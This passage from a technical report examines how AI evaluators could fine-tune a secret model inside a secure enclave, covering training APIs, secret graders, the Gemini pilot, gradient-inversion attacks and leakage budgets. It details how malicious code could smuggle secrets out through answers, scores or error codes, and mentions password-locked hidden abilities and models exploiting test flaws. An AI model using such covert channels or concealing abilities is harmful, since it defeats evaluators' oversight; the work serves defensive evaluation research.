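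Error messages can also leak confidential information. OpenAI's interface for testing a grader returns the reward, its components, the running time, the number of tokens used and the text of any error. These are useful to programmers, but error text often quotes the value that caused the failure. A fault in the owner's code could print a layer's name and dimensions, and a fault in the grader could print part of a reference answer. A confidential version of the interface could replace the error text with one of 16 agreed codes, which would convey at most four bits.

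A job form can also include a grader. Microsoft's service accepts a Python function of up to 256 KB that takes the model's answer and returns a number. The service runs the function without network access, on one processor core with 2 GB of memory, for at most two minutes. These limits protect Microsoft from the customer's code, but the customer submits that code as readable text. If the evaluator encrypted the function for the enclave, the same limits could apply to a secret grader. These limits would suit a grader that compares an answer with a reference, but probably not one for computer-security tasks, where the model may need hours on a simulated network.

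### Remote training commands

Thinking Machines released Tinker, a commercial service built on remote training commands, in October 2025. The customer writes a training loop that runs on an ordinary computer, and the company's servers do the work that needs the model. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* overview lists four main commands:

- `forward_backward` takes a batch of examples and computes the loss and gradient.
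- `optim_step` uses the accumulated gradient to update the adapter.
- `sample` generates answers from the model as trained so far.
- `save_state` stores the current weights on the server.

Each of the running example's 100 steps needs one call to `forward_backward` and one to `optim_step`. Between calls, the evaluator's loop can run any code the evaluator writes. For example, it can test the model on spare questions and stop training at the best point, or drop examples the model has already learned. It can also let the model use a tool, pass back the result and continue the exchange, which the o4-mini form did not allow.

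Other companies have adopted much the same commands. Fireworks AI documents a training service that uses Tinker's client software, and Together AI's *API Reference* describes a server that has matching command names and can train either an adapter or the full weights. An evaluator could plausibly write one training loop and use it with several owners.

Tinker was not built to keep the two parties apart. It trains open-weight models and lets customers download the result. Customers' examples go to the company's servers, and every return value goes straight to the customer. In the confidential arrangement, the training loop would run in the evaluator's compartment of the enclave instead of in the evaluator's office. Return values would then reach the evaluator's program but not its staff, and the release rule would determine what the program could pass on.

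Even so, the owner has to disclose more than it would with a job form. Tinker's commands accept token numbers, not text, so the customer needs the tokeniser. Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient* reference includes a command that fetches it and another that returns the base model's name and the adapter's rank. A confidential service could easily withhold the name, but the tokeniser is harder to withhold because the training loop has to mark which tokens the model should learn from.

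The loop also receives a stream of measurements. The *TrainingClient* reference describes the result of `forward_backward` as outputs, loss and gradients, but Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions* page lists only the total loss and a log-probability for each token (the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it). A confidential service would have to settle which of these it returns, since a full gradient reveals far more than a loss. In the running example, the log-probabilities come to 20,000 numbers per step and 2 million over the run, or 8 MB at four bytes each. Sample output from AgentScope, whose software uses similar commands, also includes the average size of the gradient and of the update. Each is a single number, but the evaluator chooses the examples and can collect as many of these numbers as the rules allow.

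A confidential service should require an expiry time for saved weights and switch off sharing between accounts. Tinker keeps saved weights indefinitely unless the customer sets an expiry time, and a customer with the right access token can load weights saved under another account.

### One step of reinforcement learning with a secret grader

Suppose the model samples answers in the owner's compartment, and they are scored in the evaluator's compartment by a grader that the owner may not read. This resembles the tool retrain, which runs reinforcement learning through Tinker but scores the answers on the user's machine. Each step uses 20 problems with 32 answers each, or 640 answers in total, which is 640,000 tokens at 1,000 tokens per answer.

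The evaluator's loop sends the problems and receives the answers. The grader marks each one, and the loop converts the marks into *advantages*, for example by subtracting the average mark for the same problem. If 8 of the 32 answers are correct and earn one point each, the average is 0.25, so a correct answer gets +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. The owner's compartment then computes

loss = − Σ (p / q) × A

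where the sum runs over all tokens, A is the advantage, q is the probability the model gave a token when it sampled the answer, and p is the probability it gives that token in the training pass. The ratio p / q corrects for small differences between the sampling and training software, which can assign slightly different probabilities even when the weights are the same.

With Tinker's commands, eight messages cross in each step:

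| Message | Direction | Contents | What it could disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling request | Evaluator to owner | 20 problems, the number and maximum length of answers, the randomness setting | The evaluator's problems |
| Answers | Owner to evaluator | 640 answers, with q for every token | A large sample of the model's behaviour |
| Training request | Evaluator to owner | The answers and q values again, the advantages, the name of the loss | The grader's marks |
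| Training result | Owner to evaluator | p for every token, the total loss | Differences between the owner's sampling and training software |
| Update request | Evaluator to owner | The learning rate and other optimiser settings | The evaluator's training method |
| Update receipt | Owner to evaluator | Confirmation, perhaps with the size of the update | A number computed from both parties' secrets |
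| Save request | Evaluator to owner | A label and an expiry time | Little, if the label is meaningless |
| Handle | Owner to evaluator | A reference to the new version, used for the next sampling request | The time the step finished |

Some servers add further messages. Together AI's server, for example, returns a ticket for each training request, which the client uses to check repeatedly whether the result is ready. The client can therefore determine quite precisely when the work finished.

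The grader's code never leaves the evaluator's compartment, but its marks are sent to the owner's compartment. After 100 steps, the owner's compartment has received marks on 64,000 answers, which could be enough to train a good imitation of the grader. The marks are therefore joint secrets, and the owner's compartment must not be able to export them. The grader's speed can also reveal its method. If it runs the model's programs against hidden tests and stops at the first failure, a nearly correct program takes longer to mark than one that fails early. Returning all 640 marks for a step together at a fixed time would prevent this leak.

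The owner's compartment could avoid much of the traffic by keeping the p and q values, numbering the answers and running the update itself. At each step, the evaluator's compartment would then receive 640 numbered answers and return 640 marks, which take 640 bits if marking is pass-or-fail. The evaluator would no longer control the loss or the details of each update, but it would keep its grader secret and could still use tasks with several turns. For most capability tests, that seems a worthwhile trade-off.

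### Why a custom loss is harder to admit than custom data

A training program processes custom data as numbers and performs the same kinds of operation whatever the text says. The owner can check the data's format and quantity, and nothing needs to go back to the evaluator until training ends. A loss function, however, is itself a program. If it runs in the owner's compartment, it can read the model's outputs and do something unexpected with them, and in general no automatic check can establish everything that an arbitrary program will do. If it runs in the evaluator's compartment, the model's outputs have to be sent there at every training step.

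Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* page explains how Tinker takes the latter course without sending the function to the server. Write ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on for the log-probabilities of the target tokens, which depend on the weights θ. The customer's loss is some function f of them:

L(θ) = f(ℓ₁(θ), ℓ₂(θ), …)

The server runs the model and sends the log-probabilities to the customer. The customer's computer works out how much the loss would change with each one, gᵢ = ∂f/∂ℓᵢ, and returns those numbers. The server holds them fixed and uses a simpler loss:

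S(θ) = Σᵢ gᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

By the chain rule, S has the same gradient as L at the current weights, so the update is the same as the customer's function would have produced. The extra pass through the model increases computation by half and can triple the time.

One of the page's examples is a multiple-choice question about the capital of France, with a loss that compares only the four answer letters. Suppose the model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 among those letters, and B is correct. The loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, and the customer's computer returns 0.2, −0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The owner's server never receives the loss function, but the one negative number shows which answer is correct. The returned numbers therefore need the same protection as the evaluator's data.

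An owner that wants to permit data but not custom losses may unintentionally allow some custom losses. The simpler loss S is the ordinary training loss with a weight on each token, and Tinker's standard command already accepts such weights. If the owner returns log-probabilities and accepts arbitrary weights, the evaluator can therefore use any loss of this kind. To prevent this, the owner could withhold the log-probabilities or restrict the weights to 0 and 1. The evaluator could use the advantages in reinforcement learning in the same way, so they need a restriction too.

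The method works only for losses that depend on the model's output probabilities. A loss that depends on internal activations, such as the one used for circuit-breaking, requires code that runs alongside the weights.

### Code that runs beside the weights

Confined code gives the evaluator the most freedom. The evaluator can write its own optimiser, read activations for reference-grafting or train on internal activations. But to write such code, it would normally need to know the software library, the names and shapes of the layers it adapts or edits, and the memory limits, which depend on how the owner divides the model among processors. The owner could hide some of this behind general labels, such as "attention output, 40% of the way up", and let its own code translate them.

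Confinement has to cover the program's permitted outputs as well as its network access. If the release rule lets the evaluator read 500 answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, each token can carry 17 bits. A malicious program could then hide roughly 1 MB of the owner's secrets in the answers it controls. Extracting all 140 GB of base weights this way would take about 130,000 such tests, but a description of the model's architecture would fit into one. A limit on output therefore protects the weights much better than it protects the architecture.

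Each party may also want to hide its code from the other. *In Enclave Verification of Privacy Compliance* aims to verify inside the enclave that a secret program follows the data owner's privacy policy, without exposing the program. Trask and colleagues take a different approach in the pilot that Google and its partners announced in August 2026.

### The Gemini pilot and its predecessor

The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model whose weights Google keeps secret. The evaluator was AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies. Its questions came from a reserve set for AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons, and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. No model had processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second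 evaluation with its own private prompts.

PySyft, OpenMined's software for computing on data that its users cannot see, managed the exchange. Trask and colleagues set out the procedure:

1. The owner gathers its weights and inference code, and the evaluator gathers its questions and evaluation code.
2. One party starts and pays for the enclave. Its only special power is to switch the enclave off.
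3. Both parties obtain an attestation and check the software.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each party can upload a *mock*, a fake version of its model or dataset with the same interface, for the other to develop against. For a standard interface, naming it is enough.
5. Each party uploads its real assets and code, with any secret parts of the code redacted.
6. Each party reviews the other's redacted code and approves it.
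7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to whoever they agreed should receive it.

Redaction relies on secret code being built from ordinary operations, such as addition and multiplication, that come from public libraries like PyTorch. The parties agree on an *allowlist* of library calls that cannot send data out of the enclave, and a tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden passages make only those calls. The evaluator can then approve code it has not fully read, and the owner can do the same for a secret evaluation method.

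The pilot did not fully meet this standard. Rewriting Gemini's inference code to use only open-source layers was too much work, so some proprietary methods remained, and "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". AVERI knew this and accepted the set-up. Google also remained part of the trust chain, because its services signed and verified the attestation, and outsiders could not reproduce the exact builds of the enclave's operating system.

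AVERI encrypted the questions, and its staff decrypted and marked the answers. This gave some protection, because if Google had hidden code that copied a question into an answer, the copy would have gone back to AVERI. According to OpenMined, Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses, and the evaluators could not see the weights. This would not have stopped hidden code from sending the questions out another way, which the allowlist was meant to prevent. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), and published no safety score for the model.

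The 2024 trial with GPT-2 used PySyft on a much smaller scale. Its dataset had five rows, and the researcher could see the model's whole architecture. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report that preparing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the assets, running the model and returning the results took only 71 seconds of that, and people accounted for nearly all the delay. Two years later, the Gemini team still found legal agreements and code review to be the main bottleneck.

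### What the same approval would involve for training

Both pilots ran only inference, so the parties could agree on the code before the run. Training code usually changes after each failed attempt, so a procedure with a single approval suits it poorly. At 28 minutes each, approvals for the 36 runs in the earlier example would take about 17 hours of joint calls. The 28-minute figure comes from a toy evaluation with a public model.

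OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies* guide describes PySyft's standard input rule, which ties approved code to one named asset, and its standard output rule, which lets the code run once. The guide also shows how to write a custom rule that allows an agreed number of runs and releases only named outputs, which it calls "an ideal tool for a machine learning pipeline". So the parties could approve one training program for 36 runs and let the learning rate, dataset size and random seed vary within set limits.

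The policy would have to do more than count runs. Training creates new assets, such as checkpoints and adapters, that neither party uploaded and that a rule tied to one original asset would not cover. The policy would have to let the program reuse these assets, while ensuring that each new experiment starts from clean base weights. It would also have to keep a running total of the information released, because the evaluator can use each result to design the next run.

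The allowlist would also have to permit more calls. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on one processor with 80 GB of memory, but the 140 GB model in the running example needs several. Those processors have to exchange activations and gradients during training, and the program has to write checkpoints to storage. An inference allowlist would exclude calls that move data between processors or onto disk, so the parties would need versions of those calls that can reach only approved processors and encrypted storage inside the protected system.

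Testing the code on a mock model with random weights would expose most programming errors before the real model was involved. Testing on a public model of similar size could expose memory problems and show whether the training was stable. Neither test can show why the real model's score stayed low. If the evaluator then wants a different learning rate, the existing approval can cover it, but both parties have to review the changed code if the evaluator wants a different algorithm or the owner fixes a fault in its own part. They could limit each review to the changes and automate the redaction check. PySyft accepts code after the enclave has started, so a revision need not require uploading the weights again.

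Frequent revisions also make it more likely that a tired reviewer will approve something harmful, so confinement has to work even when review fails. GitLab's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026), a security advisory, reports that PySyft versions up to 0.9.5 ran approved code inside the server's process without proper isolation, so a user with few privileges could take over the server by getting a malicious function approved. The Gemini pilot used a later version, 0.10, which the advisory does not list as affected. For training, the owner would need evidence that the evaluator's program runs in a separate process that can reach only the permitted commands and files.

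## What do gradients and updated weights give away?

An engineer who wants to know why a training run failed may ask to see its gradients. In the running example, each step produces a 168 MB file of them. Someone who also has the model can often recover the training text from such a file, even though it contains only small decimal numbers and no readable biology questions. Other numbers from the same calculation can reveal the owner's weights.

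### The gradient of a single layer

Most of a language model's parameters belong to *linear layers*, which multiply an input vector x by a weight matrix W:

y = Wx

On the way back through the model, the program computes an error signal δ, which says how the loss would change with each entry of y. The gradient for the weights is then

∂L/∂W = δxᵀ

For a single token, the gradient of a linear layer's weights is a table in which each row is the layer's input x multiplied by one entry of δ, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. If x = (1, 0, 2) and δ = (0.5, −1), the rows are (0.5, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, −2), so anyone who sees the table knows x up to a scale factor. In the first layer of a Llama-type model, x is a fixed vector that stands for one token. The owner has the list of these vectors and can identify the token by finding the vector that matches.

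The layer also passes an error signal back to its own input:

∂L/∂x = Wᵀδ

This *input gradient* puts the owner's secret at risk. When δ is (1, 0), the input gradient is the first row of W, and when δ is (0, 1), it is the second. Other values of δ work if the evaluator knows them and they are linearly independent. The evaluator can put these values in the columns of a matrix D and the corresponding input gradients in the columns of G, then solve G = WᵀD for W. An 8,192 × 8,192 matrix would take 8,192 input gradients.

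The evaluator doesn't know δ in the middle of a model, because δ there depends on the owner's later layers. It can know δ at the output, where, with the ordinary training loss, δ is the model's probability for each token in the vocabulary, with 1 subtracted for the correct token. An evaluator that received all those probabilities, along with the gradient for the last hidden state, could work out almost everything about the output matrix.

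Even without gradients, evaluators could use log-probabilities to infer a model's size and architecture, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. In the running example, a full list of log-probabilities has about 128,000 entries, but the model computes them from only 8,192 numbers. Anyone who collects more than about 8,192 such lists can work out that number, which is the model's width.

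An adapter changes the layer to y = W₀x + BAx, and training produces two gradients:

∂L/∂B = δ(Ax)ᵀ

∂L/∂A = Bᵀδxᵀ

B starts at zero, so the gradient for A is zero at the first step. The gradient for B then depends on x only through Ax, which has 16 numbers where x has 8,192. For a single token, 16 numbers are enough to identify the vocabulary entry if the attacker knows A. After the first update, B is no longer zero, and the gradient for A has rows proportional to the full x. A small adapter therefore limits how many tokens an attacker can separate, but it does not hide them.

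### Recovering text from a batch

Most methods for recovering text come from research on *federated learning*, in which participants train a shared model on their private data and send only gradients to a central server. The server is in much the same position as the owner here, since it has the model but not the text.

A batch contains many tokens, and the gradient adds up their contributions:

∂L/∂W = Σₜ δₜxₜᵀ

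Each row is now a mixture of all the token vectors. *DAGER* (2024), the first method to recover whole batches of text exactly from a language model's gradients, identifies the tokens by checking which token vectors lie in the space these rows span. That space contains the vector of every token in the batch. In the running example, a batch of 100 tokens spans at most 100 of the 8,192 dimensions, so the vector of any other token almost certainly lies outside it.

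The attacker tests every token in the vocabulary against the first layer's gradient and keeps the ones that fit, which gives an unordered set. To assemble sentences from this set, the attacker runs possible openings through the first layer, checks the results against the second layer's gradient, and extends the openings that fit one token at a time.

The exact method works only when the batch has fewer tokens than the model has dimensions, so wider models leak more text. With a batch of 128 sentences, it largely failed on GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, but recovered nearly all of them on Llama 2 7B, which has 4,096. It also recovered over 99% of a single sentence from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which has the same shape as the running example.

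A batch in the running example has 20 demonstrations and 20,000 tokens, well above the limit of 8,192. But training programs often save memory by processing a batch in pieces and adding up the gradients. A piece with one demonstration has only 1,000 tokens, so a program that logged these partial gradients would lose the protection of the larger batch. Adapters lower the limit to their rank, which is 16 here, because the gradient for A has only that many rows. *DAGER* tested adapters with a rank of 256, after first training the model for three passes so that B was no longer zero.

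Later attacks relax these limits. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) generates many candidate sentences, computes the gradient each would have produced, and looks for a small set whose gradients add up to the observed one. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaces *DAGER*'s yes-or-no test with a distance from the slice, and adjusts the token vectors to reduce that distance. This method tolerates rounding. When the program stored gradients at 16-bit precision, *TIGER* still recovered 94.5%, while *DAGER* recovered nothing.

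Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, attack bottleneck adapters, which differ from LoRA in that they pass activations through a narrow extra layer. They note that their attack would not directly apply to other types of adapter, so it is not evidence about LoRA.

In the federated attacks so far, the server follows the rules and only observes. In *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026), the supplier of the base model tampers with it first. The supplier changes the model's position codes so that each token carries a mark, and alters the layers to pass tokens along unchanged. The gradient of each column of an adapter matrix then contains one token's vector. With rank 4, each layer yields four tokens, so four layers yield a 16-token sentence.

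The table gives the main results. Most of the scores are ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap in single tokens between the recovered and original text. Li and Li's score also accounts for word order, and Sami and colleagues report the share of tokens recovered.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Text in the batch | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DAGER* | Full gradients, Llama 2 7B | 128 short sentences | 98% to 99.7% |
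| *DAGER* | Rank-256 LoRA gradients, Llama 3.1 8B | 4 short sentences | About 95% |
| Li and Li | Full gradients, GPT-J 6B | 16 film reviews of up to 512 tokens | 76%, against 32% for *DAGER* |
| Kalikman and colleagues | Full gradients, Gemma 3 4B | 8 passages of 16 tokens | 92% |
| Chen and colleagues | Bottleneck-adapter gradients, Qwen2.5 7B | 128 short sentences | 100% |
| Sami and colleagues | Rank-4 LoRA gradients, tampered RoBERTa | 8 sentences of 16 tokens | 98% to 99.8% |
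| Sami and colleagues | The same | 64 sentences of 16 tokens | 42% to 52% |

Li and Li's 16 reviews can hold up to 8,192 tokens, twice the width of GPT-J, so having more tokens in a batch than the model has dimensions does not make full gradients safe. None of these experiments recovered text from an untampered LoRA run like the running example, which has rank 16 and 20,000 tokens per batch. This is limited reassurance, because attacks keep improving and someone who has saved a gradient can wait for a better attack.

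The tampering attack is a particular concern here because the owner supplies the base model. With 79 usable layers and rank 16, the same design could in principle collect 79 × 16 = 1,264 tokens in one step, more than a whole demonstration. The owner would have to adapt it, since Llama-type models encode position differently. The attack also ruins the model's performance, but it needs only one step, after which the owner could restore the real weights. The evaluator therefore needs proof that the same base weights stayed in place throughout, and a rule against exporting gradients.

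*Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in image models. LoRA weakened the gradient signal, but a server that required extra trainable position codes could still reconstruct private images.

### Clipping, noise and larger batches

The standard defence has two parts. The program first *clips* each demonstration's gradient, shrinking it if its length exceeds a limit C. It then adds random noise in proportion to that limit and averages over the n demonstrations in the batch:

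g = (1/n) [Σᵢ clip(gᵢ) + N(0, σ²C²)]

Clipping each demonstration's gradient and adding enough noise gives *differential privacy*, a guarantee that leaving out any one demonstration changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small permitted chance of failure. Clipping alone does not hide a single demonstration, because it only rescales δxᵀ, whose rows remain proportional to x.

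Noise mild enough to leave training intact does not stop the attacks. Kalikman and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B with different amounts of noise and found that its quiz accuracy fell only when the noise level σ exceeded 0.01. At σ = 0.001, their attack still recovered 71% of a single 16-token passage, though only 19% of a batch of eight. They added noise without clipping, so they did not test full differential privacy.

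Chen and colleagues did clip the gradients, and measured the noise level σ as a multiple of the clipping limit. With σ at 0.01, the attack still recovered everything. At 2.0 it recovered less than 2%, but the model was unusable. *AEGIS* (2026) reports that even large amounts of noise failed to stop algebraic attacks like *DAGER*'s. The two papers disagree about whether strong noise protects the text, but neither found a noise level that protected it and left the model usable.

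Deleting most of the gradient is no better. Chen and colleagues set the smallest 90% of entries to zero and still recovered about 65% of the text. With 99% deleted, they recovered about 25%.

Adapters make noise more expensive. If the program adds noise N_B to B and N_A to A, their product becomes

(B + N_B)(A + N_A) = BA + BN_A + N_BA + N_BN_A

and the last three terms all disturb the model. Wen and Xu (2025), in *Differentially Private Federated Low Rank Adaptation Beyond Fixed-Matrix*, describe the resulting dilemma. Training both matrices amplifies the noise, while freezing one of them limits what the adapter can learn. Their own method updates both through compressed summaries and did better than earlier ones.

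The total noise also grows with the size of the adapter. With σ = 1, the noise across 84 million parameters has a length of about 9,200 × C, while the 20 clipped gradients in a batch add up to at most 20 × C. This ratio overstates the harm, because much of the noise falls in directions that hardly affect the model, but it explains why private training works best with very large batches.

Differential privacy has a deeper conflict with elicitation because it limits the influence of any single demonstration. In experiments by Greenblatt, Taylor and their colleagues, a single demonstration often recovered most of a hidden ability, so strong protection would suppress the effect the evaluator is looking for. Also, if all 2,000 demonstrations teach the same dangerous procedure, hiding the contribution of each one does not hide the procedure.

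There is only one evaluator, so it cannot rely on averaging over more people's data either, as federated learning does. It could put all 2,000 demonstrations into one batch, but each pass through the data would then give one update instead of 100. Li and Li recovered meaningful text even from batches of 128 reviews.

All these defences sacrifice accuracy so that gradients can leave the enclave, but a capability evaluation has little need to release them. The engineer with the failed run can usually manage with the gradient's length at each step and a warning if any entry is not a valid number.

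### What the tuned weights reveal

The difference between the weights before and after a training run is the sum of all the updates. With plain gradient descent, that sum is again a mixture of the training tokens' vectors, as long as the run is short enough that the vectors hardly change. *DAGER* tested this by training GPT-2 on 16 sentences for ten passes in batches of four, and recovered about 95% of the text from the weight difference after those 40 updates. A pair of checkpoints from before and after a run therefore needs the same protection as a gradient.

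The owner always has the weights from before fine-tuning, so merging the adapter into them does not hide the update from the owner. The owner can also run the tuned model and prompt it for memorised demonstrations.

An evaluator that received one merged copy would already have a working model that it could keep, so the release rule has to forbid this outright. Several copies would let it recover the original as well. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, start from the fact that each merged matrix is the same base matrix plus a different low-rank change:

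W′ᵢ = W + Mᵢ, with the rank of Mᵢ at most r

Subtracting one copy from another removes W and leaves Mᵢ − Mⱼ, whose rank reveals how large the adapters were. The recovery then goes as follows:

1. Take the average of all the merged matrices as a first guess at W.
2. Subtract the guess from each copy and keep only the r strongest components of what remains. This estimates each Mᵢ.
3. Subtract these estimates from the copies and average again, which gives a better guess at W.
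4. Repeat until the guess stops changing.

The method works without any data and without running the model. Horwitz and colleagues recovered an image classifier almost perfectly from five fine-tuned versions, and report that a cluster of desktop graphics cards could recover Mistral 7B in under five minutes. They were concerned that an owner who publishes several safety-trained versions made this way may also be letting others recover the unsafe original. The 36 runs in the earlier example would supply 36 merged copies of the same base model.

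The adapter does not contain the base weights and does not work without them. But the shapes of its matrices reveal the widths of the owner's layers, and the number of matrices reveals how many layers it adapts. The adapter file also has enough room to hold the evaluator's whole training set about 40 times over. The file is 168 MB, or about 1.3 billion bits, while the 2 million training tokens, at 17 bits each, amount to at most 34 million bits.

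Training does not use a file that efficiently, but even if each adapter parameter could store only two useful bits out of 16, the total would be 168 million bits, five times the size of the training set. A rank-1 adapter would have a sixteenth of the parameters and, at two bits each, could store about 10 million bits, just under a third of the text. The evaluator would give up training capacity, and the adapter could still reveal its most sensitive passages. Capacity calculations can rule out a complete copy of the training set, but they can't show that an adapter is safe to release.

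### Answers from the tuned model

The 500 test answers contain 500,000 tokens, or up to 8.5 million bits. If the training worked, the answers are hazardous, because a correct answer to a question about making a weapon is dangerous information. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator with fine-tuning access can learn about harmful capabilities and ways around safeguards, and that this information would help an attacker if the evaluator leaked it.

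Someone could also use the answers to copy the model's abilities. The password-lock experiments used between 1 and 512 demonstrations to bring out an ability, so 500 good answers from the tuned model could bring out the same ability in an open model that has it in latent form. Reinforcement learning produces much more text. The 64,000 answers in the earlier example come to 64 million tokens, which is 32 times the evaluator's own training data and much of what someone would need to train an imitation of the model.

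Grading the answers inside the enclave avoids most of this exposure. People still need to read some answers to check that the grader works and that the model is not exploiting a flaw in the test. The parties could let a few named reviewers read a random sample of ten answers, with hazardous details removed unless the check depends on them. This would still release up to 170,000 bits, so the release rule should treat it as a separate exception.

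### Splitting the model between the parties

Some designs try to avoid moving whole secrets by dividing the model. In *split learning*, the evaluator runs the first few layers on its own machines and sends the activations to the owner, who runs the remaining layers and returns an error signal. The raw text never leaves the evaluator's premises, and split learning doesn't need an enclave.

The owner has to hand over real layers, including the token vectors, and can still recover the evaluator's text from the hidden states. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) builds on a proof that, under mild conditions, no two inputs to a decoder model such as Llama produce the same final hidden states, so in principle the hidden states determine the text. The paper's method for recovering the text needs the model's weights, tokeniser and token vectors, all of which the owner has. The error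 signals sent back to the evaluator depend on the owner's layers, so they give the evaluator information about those layers.

Cryptography can hide some of these values, but existing schemes reveal others to save time. *VeilTune* (2026) attacks several protocols in which one party has a private adapter for a public model and another party has the data. In every protocol, the party with the data could extract a usable copy of the adapter. One protocol revealed hidden states, and observing them was enough to build a copy that agreed with the original on 99.2% of test inputs in one task and 99.5% in another. Protocols that revealed only output scores resisted passive observation, but an attacker that chose its inputs could still copy the adapter.

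These attacks do not contradict the protocols' security proofs, which allow the parties to see those values. They targeted a fairly small classifier, RoBERTa-large, with a public base model. A secret base model would make copying harder for the evaluator. Even so, *VeilTune* concludes that a protocol must hide every value that depends on the adapter throughout training.

In *offsite-tuning*, the owner sends the evaluator a few of the model's real layers and a compressed imitation of the rest. The evaluator trains the real layers, using the imitation in place of the missing ones, and sends them back for the owner to fit into the full model. The evaluator therefore gets some real weights and an approximate copy of the others, though never the full model. The owner doesn't see the training text directly, but the returned layers may have memorised it.

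Offsite-tuning is also poorly suited to capability elicitation because the evaluator trains a substitute for the model it wants to measure. If a hidden ability or the mechanism suppressing it lies in the part the owner compressed, training may not affect it. A low score would then be even harder to interpret than usual.

Keeping the weights, text, gradients and adapter inside one enclave avoids these exchanges and lets the evaluator train the real model. However, both parties then depend on the same hardware, and a failure there could expose everything at once. Split designs without an enclave avoid that dependence, but they leak information even when they work as intended. For a valuable model and dangerous training data, the enclave seems the better choice.

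### Pour Demain's controlled exit

Alejandro Tlaie, of Tlaie and Farrell, has since worked at Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank on AI policy, on an enclave design that lets evaluators examine a model's internals without reading its weights. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe the design in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, written on behalf of Tinfoil, the company whose enclaves host it. The evaluator can record and alter activations, obtain input gradients, and see which specialised sub-networks handle each token. Controls at the exit restrict and monitor the data the evaluator takes out.

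Input gradients show how changing each part of a prompt would affect the answer, which helps an evaluator search for better prompts. They are also large. The gradient for each token has 8,192 numbers, or 16 KB at two bytes each, so the gradients for 500 questions of 1,000 tokens would come to 8.2 GB, about 6% of the size of the base weights.

An input gradient for the whole model combines the effects of 80 layers, so the evaluator could not solve for the weights directly, as in the single-layer example. The gradient would still be a very large release. Releasing one importance score per token instead would take only 1 MB. Better still, the search could run inside the enclave, which would release only the best prompt.

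Pour Demain has tested part of this design. It ran GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave with eight H200 processors and read the activations with vllm-lens, an open-source tool from AISI. It also demonstrated the access controls. The enclave's protections added about a third to the running time, mostly because the tool switches off a shortcut that normally reduces traffic between processors.

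*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes an architecture with similar parts. An "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" provides signals from inside the model without revealing raw parameters, and a controlled exit limits how much an evaluator could extract. According to the abstract, the underlying enclave technology is ready for use, but the interface still "requires implementation and empirical validation".

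McCann-Sayles and Verma do not list training among the kinds of access, and the abstract does not mention weight updates. The design could therefore suit reference-grafting, which requires reading and setting activations, better than fine-tuning. To support fine-tuning, it would have to store an adapter that the interface could use but never export. The exit controls would also have to protect the evaluator's text from the owner, since that text could appear in the tuned model's answers.

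### Setting the release allowance

A release rule can start from the most information each object could carry. For scale, the evaluator's training set is 34 million bits.

| Object | Maximum size in bits | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| Total score out of 500 | 9 | Release to both parties |
| Pass or fail for each question | 500 | Release to the evaluator, once |
| Average loss at each of 100 steps | 3,200 | Round heavily, or release only a verdict on whether training was stable |
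| 500 answers | 8.5 million | Keep inside, except for a small reviewed sample |
| Log-probability of every training token | 64 million | Keep inside |
| Adapter | 1.3 billion | Keep inside |
| Adapter gradients from 100 steps | 134 billion | Keep inside |
| Merged tuned weights | 1.1 trillion | Keep inside |

Remote training commands return log-probabilities that could carry the whole training set, which is another reason to run the evaluator's training loop inside the enclave.

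Each run's release uses up part of the allowance. Suppose the parties allow the evaluator 1,000 bits for the whole evaluation. The total scores for the 36 runs use 324 bits. The evaluator can then also receive one list of 500 pass-or-fail marks, but a second would exceed the limit. Lists for all 36 runs would total 18,000 bits, enough to carry about 1,000 tokens, or one whole demonstration.

Runs can also reveal more together than separately. If a test adds one question to the previous test, and the same tuned model takes both, the difference between the two totals is the mark for the new question. Adding noise to each score helps less as runs accumulate, because averaging 36 independently noisy scores for the same result reduces the noise by a factor of six. The release rule should therefore fix the set of questions in advance and count every release against one running total for each recipient.

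Short secrets can fit into even a small allowance. The running example's 80 layers and width of 8,192 take about 21 bits, so a malicious program could hide them in three total scores. An encryption key is typically 256 bits, which would fit in 36 scores, and an evaluator with a copy of the encrypted weight file could use the key to decrypt it. The program that computes the scores should therefore have no access to keys or configuration files, and both parties need to approve how it turns answers into a score.

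The allowance has to cover failed runs as well. Each agreed error code releases up to four bits, so if the rule counted only successful runs, a program designed to fail could release bits without limit over repeated runs.

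## Is it acceptable for the owner to run the training?

Owner-run training would be much simpler than training inside an enclave, but the owner would see the evaluator's examples. This can be acceptable with a cooperative company if the test questions stay secret and the parties agree beforehand how much effort the owner will put into the training. It works badly when the training examples are too dangerous to share, and worse between rival states.

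### What access evaluators get now

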